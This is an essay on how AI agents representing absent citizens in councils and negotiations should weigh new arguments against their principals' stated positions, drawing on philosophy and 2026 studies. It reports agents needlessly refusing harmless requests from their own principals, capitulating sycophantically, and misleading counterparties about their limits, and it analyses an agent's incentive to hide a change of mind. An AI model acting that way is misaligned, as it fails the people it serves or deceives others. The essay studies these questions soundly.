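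Yudkowsky thinks that in ordinary life a helper should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Burke came close to making that claim about Bristol when he defended his record in 1780. Yudkowsky allows exceptions, such as parents and children, and says that different precautions apply to genies, his stand-in for very powerful AI. He doesn't think a genie would help Fred by granting him a fatal wish just because Fred had told it to stop arguing.

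Today's AI representatives should follow the rule for friends, because they are not yet reliable at extrapolation. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared six language models with a real panel that discussed whether to resume a halted construction project. The panel's support for resuming was 59.3% before the discussion and 59.2% after it, but all six simulations ended with a majority for stopping.

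The panel was a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample of people give their opinions before and after studying and discussing a question. Such polls are the nearest thing to a real-world check on extrapolation, and *DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that they often show substantial net changes in opinion. But they measure change across a group, so if support for tolls rises by ten points after discussion, Maria's agent still can't determine whether she would have changed her mind.

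Yudkowsky would also have an AI be cautious about acting on a distant extrapolation but quick to heed a warning from one. When a person's volition is too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer rather than guess. Maria's agent could do something similar when it half believes an argument. The argument might justify asking the council to postpone the vote, but not voting for something she opposes.

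### What would a better-informed Maria want for her?

Philosophers have used a similar idea to explain what makes something good for a person. Rosati (1995) calls these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts and traces them from Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century to John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton in the twentieth. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines giving an ordinary person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and flawless reasoning about means to ends. He calls this idealized person A+. On his account, what is good for A is what A+ would want himself to want if he were about to be put in A's actual position.

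Lonnie, a traveller abroad, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids. On balance, Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want the clear liquids, so drinking them is good for Lonnie.

Railton deliberately avoids asking what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself. For example, a fully informed person has no use for more information, but he might very much want his ignorant self to get some. Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011) describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving difficult theorems. The informed self's wish to tackle another theorem is little evidence of what would be a good life for the labourer.

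A trustee can easily confuse the two questions, because its research makes it more like the informed self than like the principal. Suppose the council will pay the toll rebate only to drivers who register online every three months. A fully informed Maria would know every deadline, so the toll would cost her almost nothing. The real Maria, like many of the commuters she worries about, would miss half of them. An agent will support the toll if it considers how the toll would suit the informed Maria. If it considers what the informed Maria would want for the real one, it has to count the missed deadlines and may vote against the toll. A trustee may use knowledge that its principal lacks, but it must not assume she has that knowledge when it predicts the consequences.

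Railton's test also needs a standard for the adviser to apply. Shemmer points out that people want things for one another for many reasons. John may want his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often for his own benefit. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent doesn't help, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, which the theory was supposed to define. Shemmer proposes that the adviser should want for me only what she could justify to me, or at least to someone I have good reason to trust.

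This is a severe restriction. If I am about to drink a glass of petrol that I think is gin, my informed self can justify telling me to stop, because I want to live. But suppose I have only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and my informed self has discovered that she loves vanilla. According to Shemmer, she can't justify wanting me to prefer vanilla unless doing so would serve a goal I already have, or should have given my other goals. Nor can she justify wanting me to convert to a religion as she did, if the evidence permits the conversion but doesn't require it.

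Shemmer treats this as a problem for Railton, since most people would say that vanilla might well be good for me. But the restriction seems about right for a representative, because someone who acts in my name needs more than a correct opinion about my good. The agent can justify its belief about rebates to Maria, or to a transport economist she trusts, by appealing to her concern for low-paid commuters. If it leaves the council chamber persuaded that fairness is overrated, it can't justify that view to her in the same way. It could justify a new weight only by deriving it from something else she cares about, such as her wish to be rid of her grudge.

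Railton's theory is about what is good for a person, and it doesn't give her agent permission to vote against her explicit instruction.

The philosopher David Enoch has questioned why anyone should look to a better-informed self. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains the challenge with Enoch's watch example. We put fresh batteries in a watch because there is a correct time and we want the watch to match it. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to improve. Similarly, if a person's own desires settle what is good for her, it is hard to see why her actual desires need improving.

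Sobel answers that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and that the happy marriage she pictures was never possible. Similarly, Maria opposed a toll that would hurt low-paid commuters, but the toll before the council may not hurt them. This gives her agent a good reason to act on better information about her options, but no reason to act as if she cared more or less about commuters.

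### Could one adviser understand every life?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had himself argued that the informed self was an unworkable standard. To rank all the lives a person might lead, the adviser would have to know what each is like to live. *Against utilitarianism*, an essay by the blogger Gwern, describes two ways the adviser might try to learn this. The adviser could live the lives one after another, but would soon know too much to experience the later ones as the person would. Or the adviser could forget each life before starting the next, but then each life would produce a separate verdict, and the verdicts might not agree. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's underlying worry that the limitations removed from the adviser "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

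Rosati reached a similar conclusion. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, describes the choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Normally, a person must be sympathetic to fully appreciate the first life and obtuse to fully appreciate the second. An adviser who could appreciate both would be too changeable to have a settled character from which to prefer either.

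These objections depend on the adviser knowing everything. Norlin suggests a more modest standard, such as knowing everything the person is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept it. *Against utilitarianism* replies that the adviser need not be infallible, since any moral theory can be made to look hopeless if it must never err. A commenter on the essay adds that two lives may be incomparable if some informed selves prefer one and some the other, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Other philosophers would let the rival views bargain in an imaginary "moral parliament".

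Maria's agent can vote on a toll without ranking whole lives. It has to find out whether rebates will reach low-paid commuters, and it could learn that without living as one. The objection matters more when a vote would change how people live, such as a vote on whether a fishing village should become a commuter suburb. Maria might come to love living in either place, so there could be two informed Marias who want different things. An agent that reported what "the informed Maria" wants would hide the fact that it had chosen between them. Her stated position is better evidence here, since she at least made that choice herself.

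Rosati's other objection is that a person may not care what her informed self wants. In Norlin's summary, the informed self needs empathy to understand how much it hurts friends to hear their faults listed. A person without empathy may be no more moved by this adviser than someone who hates chocolate would be by a self obsessed with it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's ideals are part of what motivates them, so someone who lacks empathy but wants to have it has a reason to listen. This reply works only for people who hold that ideal, so the agent would have to ask whether the person does.

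### The order of the arguments

Railton saw another difficulty. We can often say how one new fact would change what someone wants. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. We might therefore get from A to A+ by a long series of small changes, but only if their order doesn't affect the result, which Railton concedes is a big "if".

The order in which an agent reads evidence about facts need not affect its conclusion. Suppose Maria assigns a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, to the toll hurting low earners. Her agent reads a study whose results were four times as likely if the toll is harmless as if it is harmful, so it divides the odds by four, which brings them to 1 to 1. It then reads an independent survey that multiplies the odds by 3/7, which brings them to 3 to 7, a probability of 0.3. If the agent reads the survey first, the odds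 go to 12 to 7, and the study then brings them to the same 3 to 7.

Arguments about weights, though, can lead to different votes depending on the order in which the agent hears them. Suppose one speaker convinces the agent that no single value should count for more than half, and another convinces it to add 0.1 to fairness because low earners have few friends on the council. If the agent hears about the limit first, the weight of fairness falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and then rises to 0.6. With the probability of harm still at 0.8, the toll scores −0.02, and the agent votes against it. In the other order, the weight rises to 0.8 and then falls to 0.5, the toll scores +0.15, and the agent votes for it. The agent could treat the limit as a permanent rule and apply it again at the end, which would give 0.5 in either order. But it would then be giving the limit priority over the extra 0.1, and there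 may be nothing in Maria's views to support that.

Real opinions depend on order too. In a well-known American survey from around 1950, 36% of people agreed that communist reporters should be free to report from the United States when that question came first, but 73% agreed when it followed the question about American reporters in the Soviet Union. Neither figure clearly shows what people really thought. Many of them probably had no settled view about how to weigh press freedom against national security, and formed one when they answered the first question.

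An agent can at least check whether its conclusion depends on the order in which it considers the arguments. Sobel describes a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream, in which the tester changes the order of the flavours in case a lingering taste of toothpaste spoils the first. An agent could work through the arguments in many orders, and depart from Maria's stated position only if it keeps reaching the same conclusion. Railton isn't troubled if several options turn out to be equally good for a person, but the agent has only one vote. If different orders lead it to different conclusions, it should vote as she told it to.

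### Arguments that could persuade anyone of anything

Trying the arguments in every order does not help if the arguments themselves are the problem. In *New circumstances, new values?*, Stuart Armstrong observes that almost everyone approves of a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with and disapproves of brainwashing. No human can rewrite most people's goals in a ten-minute conversation, but Armstrong thinks an AI might be able to. People's approval of ordinary conversation would then be a poor guide to whether they would accept one with that AI. A commenter replies that people's values haven't changed in such a case, because they never wanted to lose control of their own minds and simply failed to foresee what the conversation would do.

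The commenter may be right about that, but extrapolation still has a problem. If one skilled speaker could persuade Maria to support the toll and another could persuade her to oppose it, there is no single answer to what she would think after hearing good arguments. Whoever selects the arguments determines the answer, and in an assembly of agents those people have their own interests in the toll. An agent might be easier or harder to sway than Maria, depending on how much, if at all, language models respond to the content of arguments.

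The obvious reply is that only legitimate persuasion should count. Anyone can check a factual claim once the city publishes how many low-paid drivers received a rebate, but no such figure can establish that fairness deserved a weight of 0.5. For weights, the agent could ask whether the same technique would have worked equally well for the other side. If ten stories about ambulances stuck in traffic would move it towards the toll, and ten about nurses who can't afford the crossing would move it back, it has learned little from either set about how Maria would weigh the two, and it should keep her weights. This test catches only crude persuasion, and Maria might still resent a subtle argument that works in only one direction.

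### Separating facts from values in practice

So far the probability of harm and the weight of fairness have been separate numbers, but Maria probably doesn't keep them apart. Suppose a commuter pays a dollar a day in tolls and gets home ten minutes earlier. Whether the toll hurts him depends on what he would have done with the dollar, what he does with the ten minutes, and what Maria counts as harm. An agent could lower its estimate of harm by quietly narrowing its definition, then report that it had only updated on the evidence.

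Beliefs and desires also influence each other. Railton notes that people who want very different careers or styles of life usually have very different beliefs, and that as people's beliefs become more alike, their desires tend to as well. He finds this encouraging because it suggests that complete information might settle what a person wants. It is also a reason for a representative to be careful. If Maria spent a month reading about bridge finance, she might come back caring less about fairness, and nobody could say how much of the change came from the facts she had learned rather than the company of bridge engineers. People's values also change over a lifetime, so it is unclear which Maria the agent should serve.

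An agent can infer little from Maria's vote alone about how much weight she gives fairness or how likely she thinks harm is. If she gives fairness a weight of 0.7 and puts the probability of harm at 0.8, the toll scores −0.19. It gets the same score if she gives fairness a weight of 0.85 and puts the probability at 0.6, so she opposes the toll equally strongly in both cases. But if new evidence puts the probability at 0.5, the toll scores +0.125 in the first case and −0.0625 in the second. An agent that knew only how strongly she had opposed the toll could not then tell which way to vote.

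The agent could find this out by asking her, before the debate, how she would vote if the toll had an even chance of hurting low-paid commuters. It should also ask whether she would still oppose the toll if it were certain to hurt nobody. If she says yes, she has some other reason for opposing it, and the evidence about rebates should not change her agent's vote.

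## Should an agent that bargains be less open to argument than one that deliberates?

Maria's agent could hear about the rebates from the city's traffic engineer or from an agent working for the company that would build the toll gates. Both might offer the same evidence, but the company makes money if her agent believes it, whether or not it is true. How readily an agent should change its mind therefore depends partly on what the other participants are trying to achieve.

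People who deliberate exchange reasons and may change their views, while people who bargain exchange concessions but keep their aims. Burke drew roughly this distinction between a deliberative assembly and a congress of ambassadors, and his complaint about members who arrive with their votes fixed applies to any deliberation. A negotiator, however, can be too open to argument, because if the other side can talk it out of its client's aims, that side can get almost anything it wants. Most council debates involve both, since members may argue about traffic forecasts in the morning and haggle over who pays in the afternoon.

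### Agents that give way, and agents that never do

Language models differ widely in how easily other models can persuade them to give money away. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, ran 1,049 games among 15 agents. One agent held $100 and was told to keep as much as possible, though it could give some away if it thought that reasonable. The other had up to ten turns to raise money for a cause, without threats or deception. Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in the amount given, while which agent asked explained 2%. With the most extreme agents excluded, the figures were 22% and 4%. Whether the appeal was for one identifiable person or for a group made almost no difference.

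The agents that lost the least money usually refused the first request outright. An agent was also less likely to give money on a turn when it described the message in its private notes as an attempt to persuade. Both habits suit an agent that guards a budget, but a deliberator needs to hear the case before it says no. Training can change these habits quickly. When Sadab and colleagues trained a small model on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant does the persuading, the share it gave away when it was holding the money rose from 12% to 84%. Anyone who trains an agent to argue well in an assembly should therefore test it again before letting it negotiate. However, the game tests loyalty more than judgment, because the holder gets nothing in return and no argument could make a gift serve the instruction to keep the money.

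Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, use the word "capitulation" for an agent that gives up its principal's stated position under pressure. In their example, a woman selling her car has told her agent that she wants at least $12,000. A buyer says he will leave unless he gets it for $11,500, and the agent agrees. The buyer has given no reason to think the car is worth less. Li and Shi blame the same training that makes chatbots sycophantic, or inclined to agree with whoever they are talking to. In a negotiation, that is the other side. (Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle phone disputes for customers.)

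Agents can also be too rigid. Three of the 13 models that Li and Shi tested refused so many requests, including harmless ones from their own principals, that they failed the principal in more than half of their runs. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, simulated negotiations over refunds, bills and sales against a scripted opponent. An agent programmed never to concede got the right result in 13% of cases, mostly those in which no acceptable deal existed. A careful rule-based agent did so in 92%. It kept to its client's limit, asked before accepting borderline offers, and showed the opponent evidence, such as a receipt dated within the return period. These reasons led the opponent to raise its offer, but the agent never took on the opponent's aims.

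An older argument for a fixed negotiator rests on commitment. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field that models human behaviour with tools from physics, describes delegation to a programmed agent as a form of commitment because the person can't change course in the heat of the moment. In experiments, people bargained more fairly through such agents than in person, but the review also cites work in which delegation made people more selfish. Whether delegation makes people fairer or more selfish, an opponent who knows that pleading won't work has less reason to plead.

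### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed that someone who doesn't know which moral theory is true could be guided by imagining an assembly whose members negotiate constantly but never change their values. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, worked out the idea in more detail.

In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has 40% credence, or degree of belief, in a theory on which only human welfare matters, and 30% in one that also counts vertebrates, including pigs but not clams. She has 10% credence in a theory that counts all animals and 20% in a rule that forbids eating pork.

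Each theory gets delegates in the parliament in proportion to Kira's credence in it, so if there are 100 seats, the four theories get 40, 30, 10 and 20.

The delegates then negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, introduce new options, or agree to back a compromise.

Finally, they vote under proportional chances voting, where each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A bloc of 51 could ignore everyone else under majority rule, but here ten delegates can move ten percentage points of probability, so even large parties have a reason to offer them something. Bostrom added a trick, kept by Newberry and Ord, in which the delegates believe there will be a lottery but the option with the most votes wins. Kira gets the compromises that the lottery encourages without the risk of drawing an option that hardly any delegate supports.

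Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry. Sixty delegates firmly oppose the pie, and the ten who speak for all animals also oppose the clams. Nobody strongly objects to the curry, although few would have picked it first. They can't prove this outcome, because the example doesn't specify how strongly each theory prefers one dish to another.

Suppose Kira reads a book that makes her take the suffering of clams more seriously. Her credence in the theory that counts all animals rises, perhaps from 10% to 25%, and that theory has 15 more seats the next time the parliament meets. Her change of mind affects how many delegates each theory has, but not what any delegate wants. The delegates can still learn facts, so a delegate for human welfare who finds out that the pie has gone off will stop voting for it. But no speech will convince that delegate that pigs matter.

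In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, one contributor suggested relaxing this by letting delegates trade small changes in their own values instead of votes, then change back after the vote. This would allow a kind of persuasion. Another replied that appeals and pleading between delegates would only complicate the model, and that the hard moral reasoning should stay inside each theory. The reply seems right for Kira, who can do all the reconsidering herself, but less obviously right for an assembly whose principals are absent.

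### Seats for people

An assembly of AI representatives should give each person the same number of seats, however good or bad their arguments are. If it allocated seats by credence, somebody would have to judge how plausible each citizen's views were, and citizens who did badly would lose their say. Kira can give few seats to a theory she finds implausible without wronging anyone, because a theory can't be harmed. But a citizen with implausible views about bridge tolls still has to use the bridge, so the assembly's decision affects him as well.

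But if the number of seats never changes, the assembly can learn only if the agents or their principals do. One solution is to put a small parliament inside each person's delegation. Everyone gets 100 seats, and each agent divides its principal's seats among the things she cares about. Maria's agent might give 70 to fairness and 30 to traffic. After hearing a good argument, it could move ten seats from fairness to traffic, and Maria would still have 100. People would remain equally represented, but the agent would have changed the relative weight of Maria's values, which she may not want it to do.

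AI agents would also discover that the lottery is fake, because they could read the rules. Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would realize this too. The assembly could hold a genuine lottery and accept that it will occasionally adopt a policy almost nobody wants, or it could let the majority win and give up some of the pressure to compromise.

### Ana, Ben and the money for parks

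Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, dropped the voting and used a standard formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. For each possible deal, it takes what each party would gain compared with having no deal, and multiplies the gains together. The solution is the deal with the largest product. In their version, the parties are moral theories, and each theory's gain is raised to the power of the person's credence in it:

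maximize (gain of theory 1)^(credence in theory 1) × (gain of theory 2)^(credence in theory 2) × …

When the parties are people with an equal say, the powers are all the same and make no difference to the answer.

Suppose Ana wants a city budget to go to parks, and Ben wants it to go to roads. Their agents have to agree on the share s that parks will get, and if they fail, nobody gets anything. Ana's gain is s and Ben's is 1 − s. The agents choose the share that maximizes the product of these gains, s(1 − s), so they settle on s = 0.5 and split the money evenly.

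Then Ben's agent makes a good case for roads, and Ana's agent partly accepts it. Ana's agent now gives parks a weight of 0.75 and roads a weight of 0.25, so it counts her gain as 0.75s + 0.25(1 − s) = 0.25 + 0.5s. Ben's gain is still 1 − s. The product of the two gains is 0.25 + 0.25s − 0.5s², which is largest at s = 0.25, so Ana's share for parks has halved.

By her original values, Ana's gain has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. She is also worse off by her new values, which put her gain at 0.375, compared with 0.5 under the old split. She still values a dollar spent on parks three times as much as a dollar spent on roads. But her agent now sees some value in every deal, even one that gives parks nothing, so it has more to lose if the talks fail. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, a party that gains little from agreement has a stronger bargaining position. At an even split, moving one percentage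 point of the budget to roads now reduces Ana's gain by 1% and increases Ben's by 2%, so the formula shifts more of the budget to roads.

If Ben's agent becomes equally sympathetic to parks, his gain is 0.75(1 − s) + 0.25s, and the best split returns to s = 0.5. Ana therefore loses by having an open-minded agent only when Ben's agent isn't open-minded too.

The formula is a fairly good guide to how real agents bargain, though not an exact one, when each side knows what the other stands to gain. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models haggled over groceries such as rice and soap. When both agents knew the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would take, the average price for each of five models was close to the Nash price. The formula fails when only one side knows both limits. With all five models, the better-informed side got the smaller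 share, contrary to theory, because it tended to give way towards the other side's extreme opening offers. The halving of Ana's share therefore shows which way one-sided openness pushes a deal, but a real loss could be larger or smaller.

### A reason to hide a change of mind

Ana's agent could avoid the loss by not revealing her new values. If it still argues as though only parks matter, the split stays at 0.5, and Ana gets 0.5 instead of 0.375, measured by those new values.

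Ana's agent has the same incentive to hide its change of mind when Ben's agent has also changed its mind. If Ben's agent admits its change, Ana gets 0.5 if her agent admits its own and 0.625 if it hides it, because hiding moves the split to 0.75 in favour of parks. If Ben's agent hides its change, Ana gets 0.375 if her agent admits its own and 0.5 if it hides it. Hiding is better for her in both cases, and the same is true for Ben.

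If they both hide, the money is split evenly, just as if they had both been honest, so they lose nothing in this small example. In a larger negotiation, they might not look for a project that serves both parks and roads, because neither agent knows that the other would now be interested.

Liu's benchmark measures the effect of a similar kind of honesty. When the careful agent added one sentence stating its client's limit, its average share of the available gain fell from 0.70 to zero. This was a worst case, because Liu programmed the opponent to offer exactly the stated limit and then hold firm, which current language models often fail to do. Still, a negotiator on the other side can use a remark like "I'm starting to see your point about roads" because it also reveals where the agent might give way.

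Agents can learn to hide things without being told to. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that even before training on financial gain, the better-informed models were misleading about their limits, though they seldom lied outright. That training made models stronger but less honest bargainers. When both sides had it, they bargained so aggressively that their combined gain was smaller than that of the untrained models. A developer who rewards an agent for good deals should expect it to become a worse participant in a deliberation.

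### What fixed positions miss

A negotiator still has reason to listen. Suppose someone proposes a tree-lined cycle route that would give Ana and Ben 0.7 each, the same numbers as in an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt. The Nash formula selects this middle option because the product of the two values is 0.49, against 0.25 for an even split. Ana's agent has to be open to new ideas to accept the route, but it doesn't have to care any less about parks.

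Agents can also find trades between separate decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She is evenly divided between utilitarianism, under which the donation matters most here, and common-sense morality, under which the killing matters most. If she takes the decisions separately, she follows the formula by tossing a coin for each, which scores 0 on average under each theory. If she takes them together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 under each theory, where the best possible score is 10.

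Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it a serious fault that the answer depends on which decisions Jenny considers together. Partly for this reason, they tentatively prefer a rival method, which adds up how good each option is according to each theory, weighted by credence. In a council, the dependence on how decisions are grouped gives power to whoever sets the agenda. A mayor who schedules the toll and the bus budget for different months may prevent a trade that would have suited everyone. But the rival method would be awkward for an assembly of agents, because it needs a common scale for how much each person cares, and every agent would have a reason to exaggerate.

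Discussion can also reveal reasons that the parties share. Ana may want parks and Ben may want roads mainly because both worry about children walking to school beside traffic. An agent instructed only to ask for park money would never discover this. An agent that knows why Ana wants parks could suggest a safe path to the school.

Current agents could bargain much better. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that language models work out early what the other side wants but don't reliably use it to make better offers. Their final deals depended heavily on the opening offers. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession made individual moves look more strategic but didn't make the deals more efficient. Similarly, in tests with Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, leading models usually completed a negotiation but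 often missed value they could have gained.

New facts are harder to handle than new options because a claimed fact may be false. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a negotiation between two different models involving a false claim about costs, and it concludes that agents need to examine the other side's claims and decide based on their own information and aims. Having that information isn't always enough, since one model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to accept offers that would have left it with a loss by its own figures.

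A bargaining agent can ask whether the speaker would have made the same claim if it were untrue. If a seller would claim high costs either way, the claim is not evidence, and the agent should not change its estimate of those costs. A supplier's invoice showing high costs is better evidence, because a seller with low costs would find it harder to produce one. The agent can apply the same test in a deliberation, but it will discount fewer claims if most speakers gain nothing from misleading it.

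### Deliberating first and bargaining afterwards

An assembly could try to get the benefits of both deliberation and bargaining by separating them. In the first phase, agents would question witnesses, look for new options and reconsider their positions. In the second, they would only make and accept offers. But agents would know the second phase was coming. If showing sympathy for roads would cost Ana money then, her agent would have a reason to conceal it during the first phase.

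The assembly can weaken that reason by settling what happens if the bargaining fails. Suppose the budget would then be split evenly. Ana's agent can admit its new sympathy for roads, because it still prefers parks and will turn down any smaller share. The two agents will leave the even split only for something both prefer, such as the cycle route. This doesn't protect Ana if the morning's speeches convert her agent completely, since an agent that had come to prefer roads would willingly give the money away. Her agent could guard against that by accepting only deals that are better than the even split under both her original values and the new ones.

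Ana could also use two agents. The first deliberates and sends the second a list of facts it has checked and options it has found. The second bargains with her original weights and never hears the speeches. If the first agent concludes that Ana should care more about roads, it can tell her.

Or the assembly could divide the money before anyone argues. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes a version of the moral parliament in which each theory's agent receives a share of the person's resources instead of seats. With people in place of theories, Ana and Ben would each control half the budget, and a good argument could affect only how each spent their half. This works for money, but not for a yes-or-no decision such as whether a bridge has a toll.

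The small parliaments inside each delegation offer less protection. If Ana's agent moves 25 of her 100 seats to roads and Ben's 100 stay with roads, parks have 75 of the 200 seats. According to Greaves's *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, the Nash solution splits a budget between two causes in proportion to the credence behind each. With seats in place of credences, parks get 0.375 of the budget. Ana loses half as much as before, because the delegates who still represent parks bargain as hard as they did before.

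| Design | What the discussion can change | What the bargaining works with | Share for parks if only Ana's agent changes its mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing if the talks fail | Beliefs, options and weights | The new weights | 0.25 |
| 100 seats per person | Beliefs, options and the division of each person's seats | The new division of seats | 0.375 |
| Even split if the talks fail | Beliefs, options and weights | The new weights, with half the budget as a fallback | 0.5 |
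| Separate negotiator | Beliefs and options | The original weights | 0.5 |
| Budget divided first | How each person spends their own half | Nothing, since the division is already settled | 0.5 |

The separate negotiator comes closest to what Maria needs, because the toll is a single decision that can't be divided. During the council's debate, her agent could accept the evidence on rebates once it had checked who would receive them. If the agents then haggled over exemptions and discounts, hers would use the corrected forecast but keep the weight of 0.7 on fairness, however persuasive the arguments about traffic had been.

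## Whom does a representative speak for after it changes its mind?

When the council's debate begins, Maria and her agent both oppose the toll. By the end, evidence about rebates has persuaded the agent to support it, but Maria, who is at work and has heard none of that evidence, is still opposed. Her agent is about to cast a vote in her name that she would not cast herself. Perhaps no one else in the city holds the agent's new view either, since it combines Maria's concerns, a traffic engineer's figures and a language model's way of weighing evidence.

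The agent might speak for Maria as she is, in which case it should vote against the toll whatever it now believes. It might speak for Maria as she would be had she heard the debate. Or it might speak only for itself while voting in her place. An agent that speaks for a better-informed Maria can cast the same vote and give the same explanation as one that speaks only for itself, so the difference has to lie in how the agent reached its new position.

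### Is it Maria's change of mind or the model's?

An agent can speak for a better-informed Maria only if there is a definite answer to what she would conclude. There probably is one about whether the rebates would reach low-paid commuters. There may not be one about how much weight fairness deserves, a problem that arises with any extrapolated volition.

The agent's new position must also depend on facts about Maria. Suppose her neighbour Tom opposes the toll because he thinks taxpayers have already paid for the bridge. Evidence about rebates doesn't address his objection, so an agent speaking for a better-informed Tom would still vote against the toll. A developer could run the same language model through the same debate with Tom's record instead of Maria's, then again with no record. If the model supports the toll every time, Maria's record made no difference to its vote.

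An agent could pass this test and still be wrong about Maria, because it might respond to her record differently than she would. It therefore also has to predict her changes of mind better than someone who assumes she will keep her position. In the simulated discussions of the halted construction project, that assumption would have been more accurate than the predictions of all six language models.

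### Assemblies that no longer resemble the public

Political theorists have argued for years about a closely related problem in deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies, whose members are ordinary people chosen at random. Some theorists would let these groups make binding decisions without voters' approval.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017) argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* that this would make a political system less democratic. People find these assemblies attractive because they seem to both mirror the public and improve its opinions by filtering them. Before the discussion, the members do mirror the public, as the respondents to a good opinion poll do. But the discussion is supposed to change their views, and once it has, those views are no longer the public's. Lafont calls it usurpation to present them as the voice of the people, and she thinks this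 kind of usurpation is unusually hard to spot because the members were so like everyone else when they started. Maria could have the same trouble with an agent that still uses her phrases and her stories about the bridge after it has dropped her opinion.

Lafont argues that if the members' opinions deserve to count because they are better informed, there is no reason to stop at a random sample of citizens. The organisers could add foreign experts, or leave out people likely to be biased, as courts do when selecting a jury. It would also be hard to explain why uninformed citizens should vote in elections. Similarly, if the agent's vote deserves to count because the agent knows more about tolls, Maria's record adds nothing to its authority, and the council might as well ask one good model to decide for the whole city.

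Another defence is that absent citizens can trust the members because the members are like them. Lafont asks which members this means. On any contested question the assembly will split, with the majority and minority drawing opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Someone who trusts Oxfam's advice on poverty can't also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the reverse. An absent citizen could read the assembly's papers to find out which side she would have joined, but then she would be relying on her own judgment, not the assembly's.

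### What makes deference blind

According to Lafont, such assemblies would require "blind deference" from everyone else. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont 2020), a reply to her critics, defines this as deferring to someone without any reason to expect that they will decide as one would have after thinking about the question with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but a voter who knows nothing about monetary policy does not if she picks a candidate who shares her aims.

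This definition allows trustees more freedom than it may first appear to. It requires only some reason to expect that the representative's decision will match what the person would think if she were informed, rather than what she thinks now. Maria's agent may therefore know much more than she does, as long as it is serving her interests, values and aims and she has some ground for believing that it is.

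Lafont argues that people can defer blindly even when they choose freely to defer. In her view, citizens who authorise a dictator do not live in a democracy merely because they could revoke the decision later. She also thinks that deference can be blind when people believe the other party is usually right. The political philosopher Robert Goodin put two cases about majority rule to her. In the first, a citizen accepts majority decisions because a mathematical proof has convinced her that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives her what she wants more often than any other rule. Lafont agrees that this citizen isn't deferring blindly. In the second, the citizen accepts majority decisions because majorities are likely to reach correct conclusions. Lafont thinks this is blind deference, since a correct decision might conflict with everything the citizen cares about.

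Maria might rely on her agent because she has found that it usually votes as she would have after hearing the evidence, or just because she believes it is cleverer than she is. Only the first reason gives her grounds for calling its votes hers.

Lafont also doubts that anyone can adopt a conclusion as their own without knowing the reasons for it. Suppose a majority decides that editing the genes of human embryos is permissible. The majority might think the procedure is harmless, or that its benefits outweigh its risks, and these reasons have different implications for what else a person should believe. "You may blindly obey decisions but you cannot blindly make them your own," she writes. If Maria learns only that her agent now supports the toll, she can't tell whether she should also support a congestion charge. If she learns that it changed its vote because of the rebates, she can ask whether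 the congestion charge also comes with rebates.

### Why listen to people who have changed their minds?

The political scientist James Fishkin, who developed the deliberative poll, agrees with Lafont that the members' opinions come to differ from the public's, and he regards this as the reason for holding the poll. On most policy questions, ordinary polls collect people's impressions of headlines, and a government that wants to listen to the public has little else to consult.

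Fishkin's example comes from Japan, where in 2011 the government was considering a switch to private pension accounts. Ordinary polls had found that nearly 70% of people liked the idea. In a deliberative poll, support fell from 69% at the start to 29% at the end. The participants had realised that they would bear the investment risk for their own retirement, and more of them came to favour a higher consumption tax to support the existing system. The government's eventual policy followed the same logic. Fishkin compares the two results to votes a jury might take before and after a trial, and thinks it would be strange to act on the earlier one. He adds that nobody has to follow the later result blindly, because the reason for the change is easy to state and anyone can consider it.

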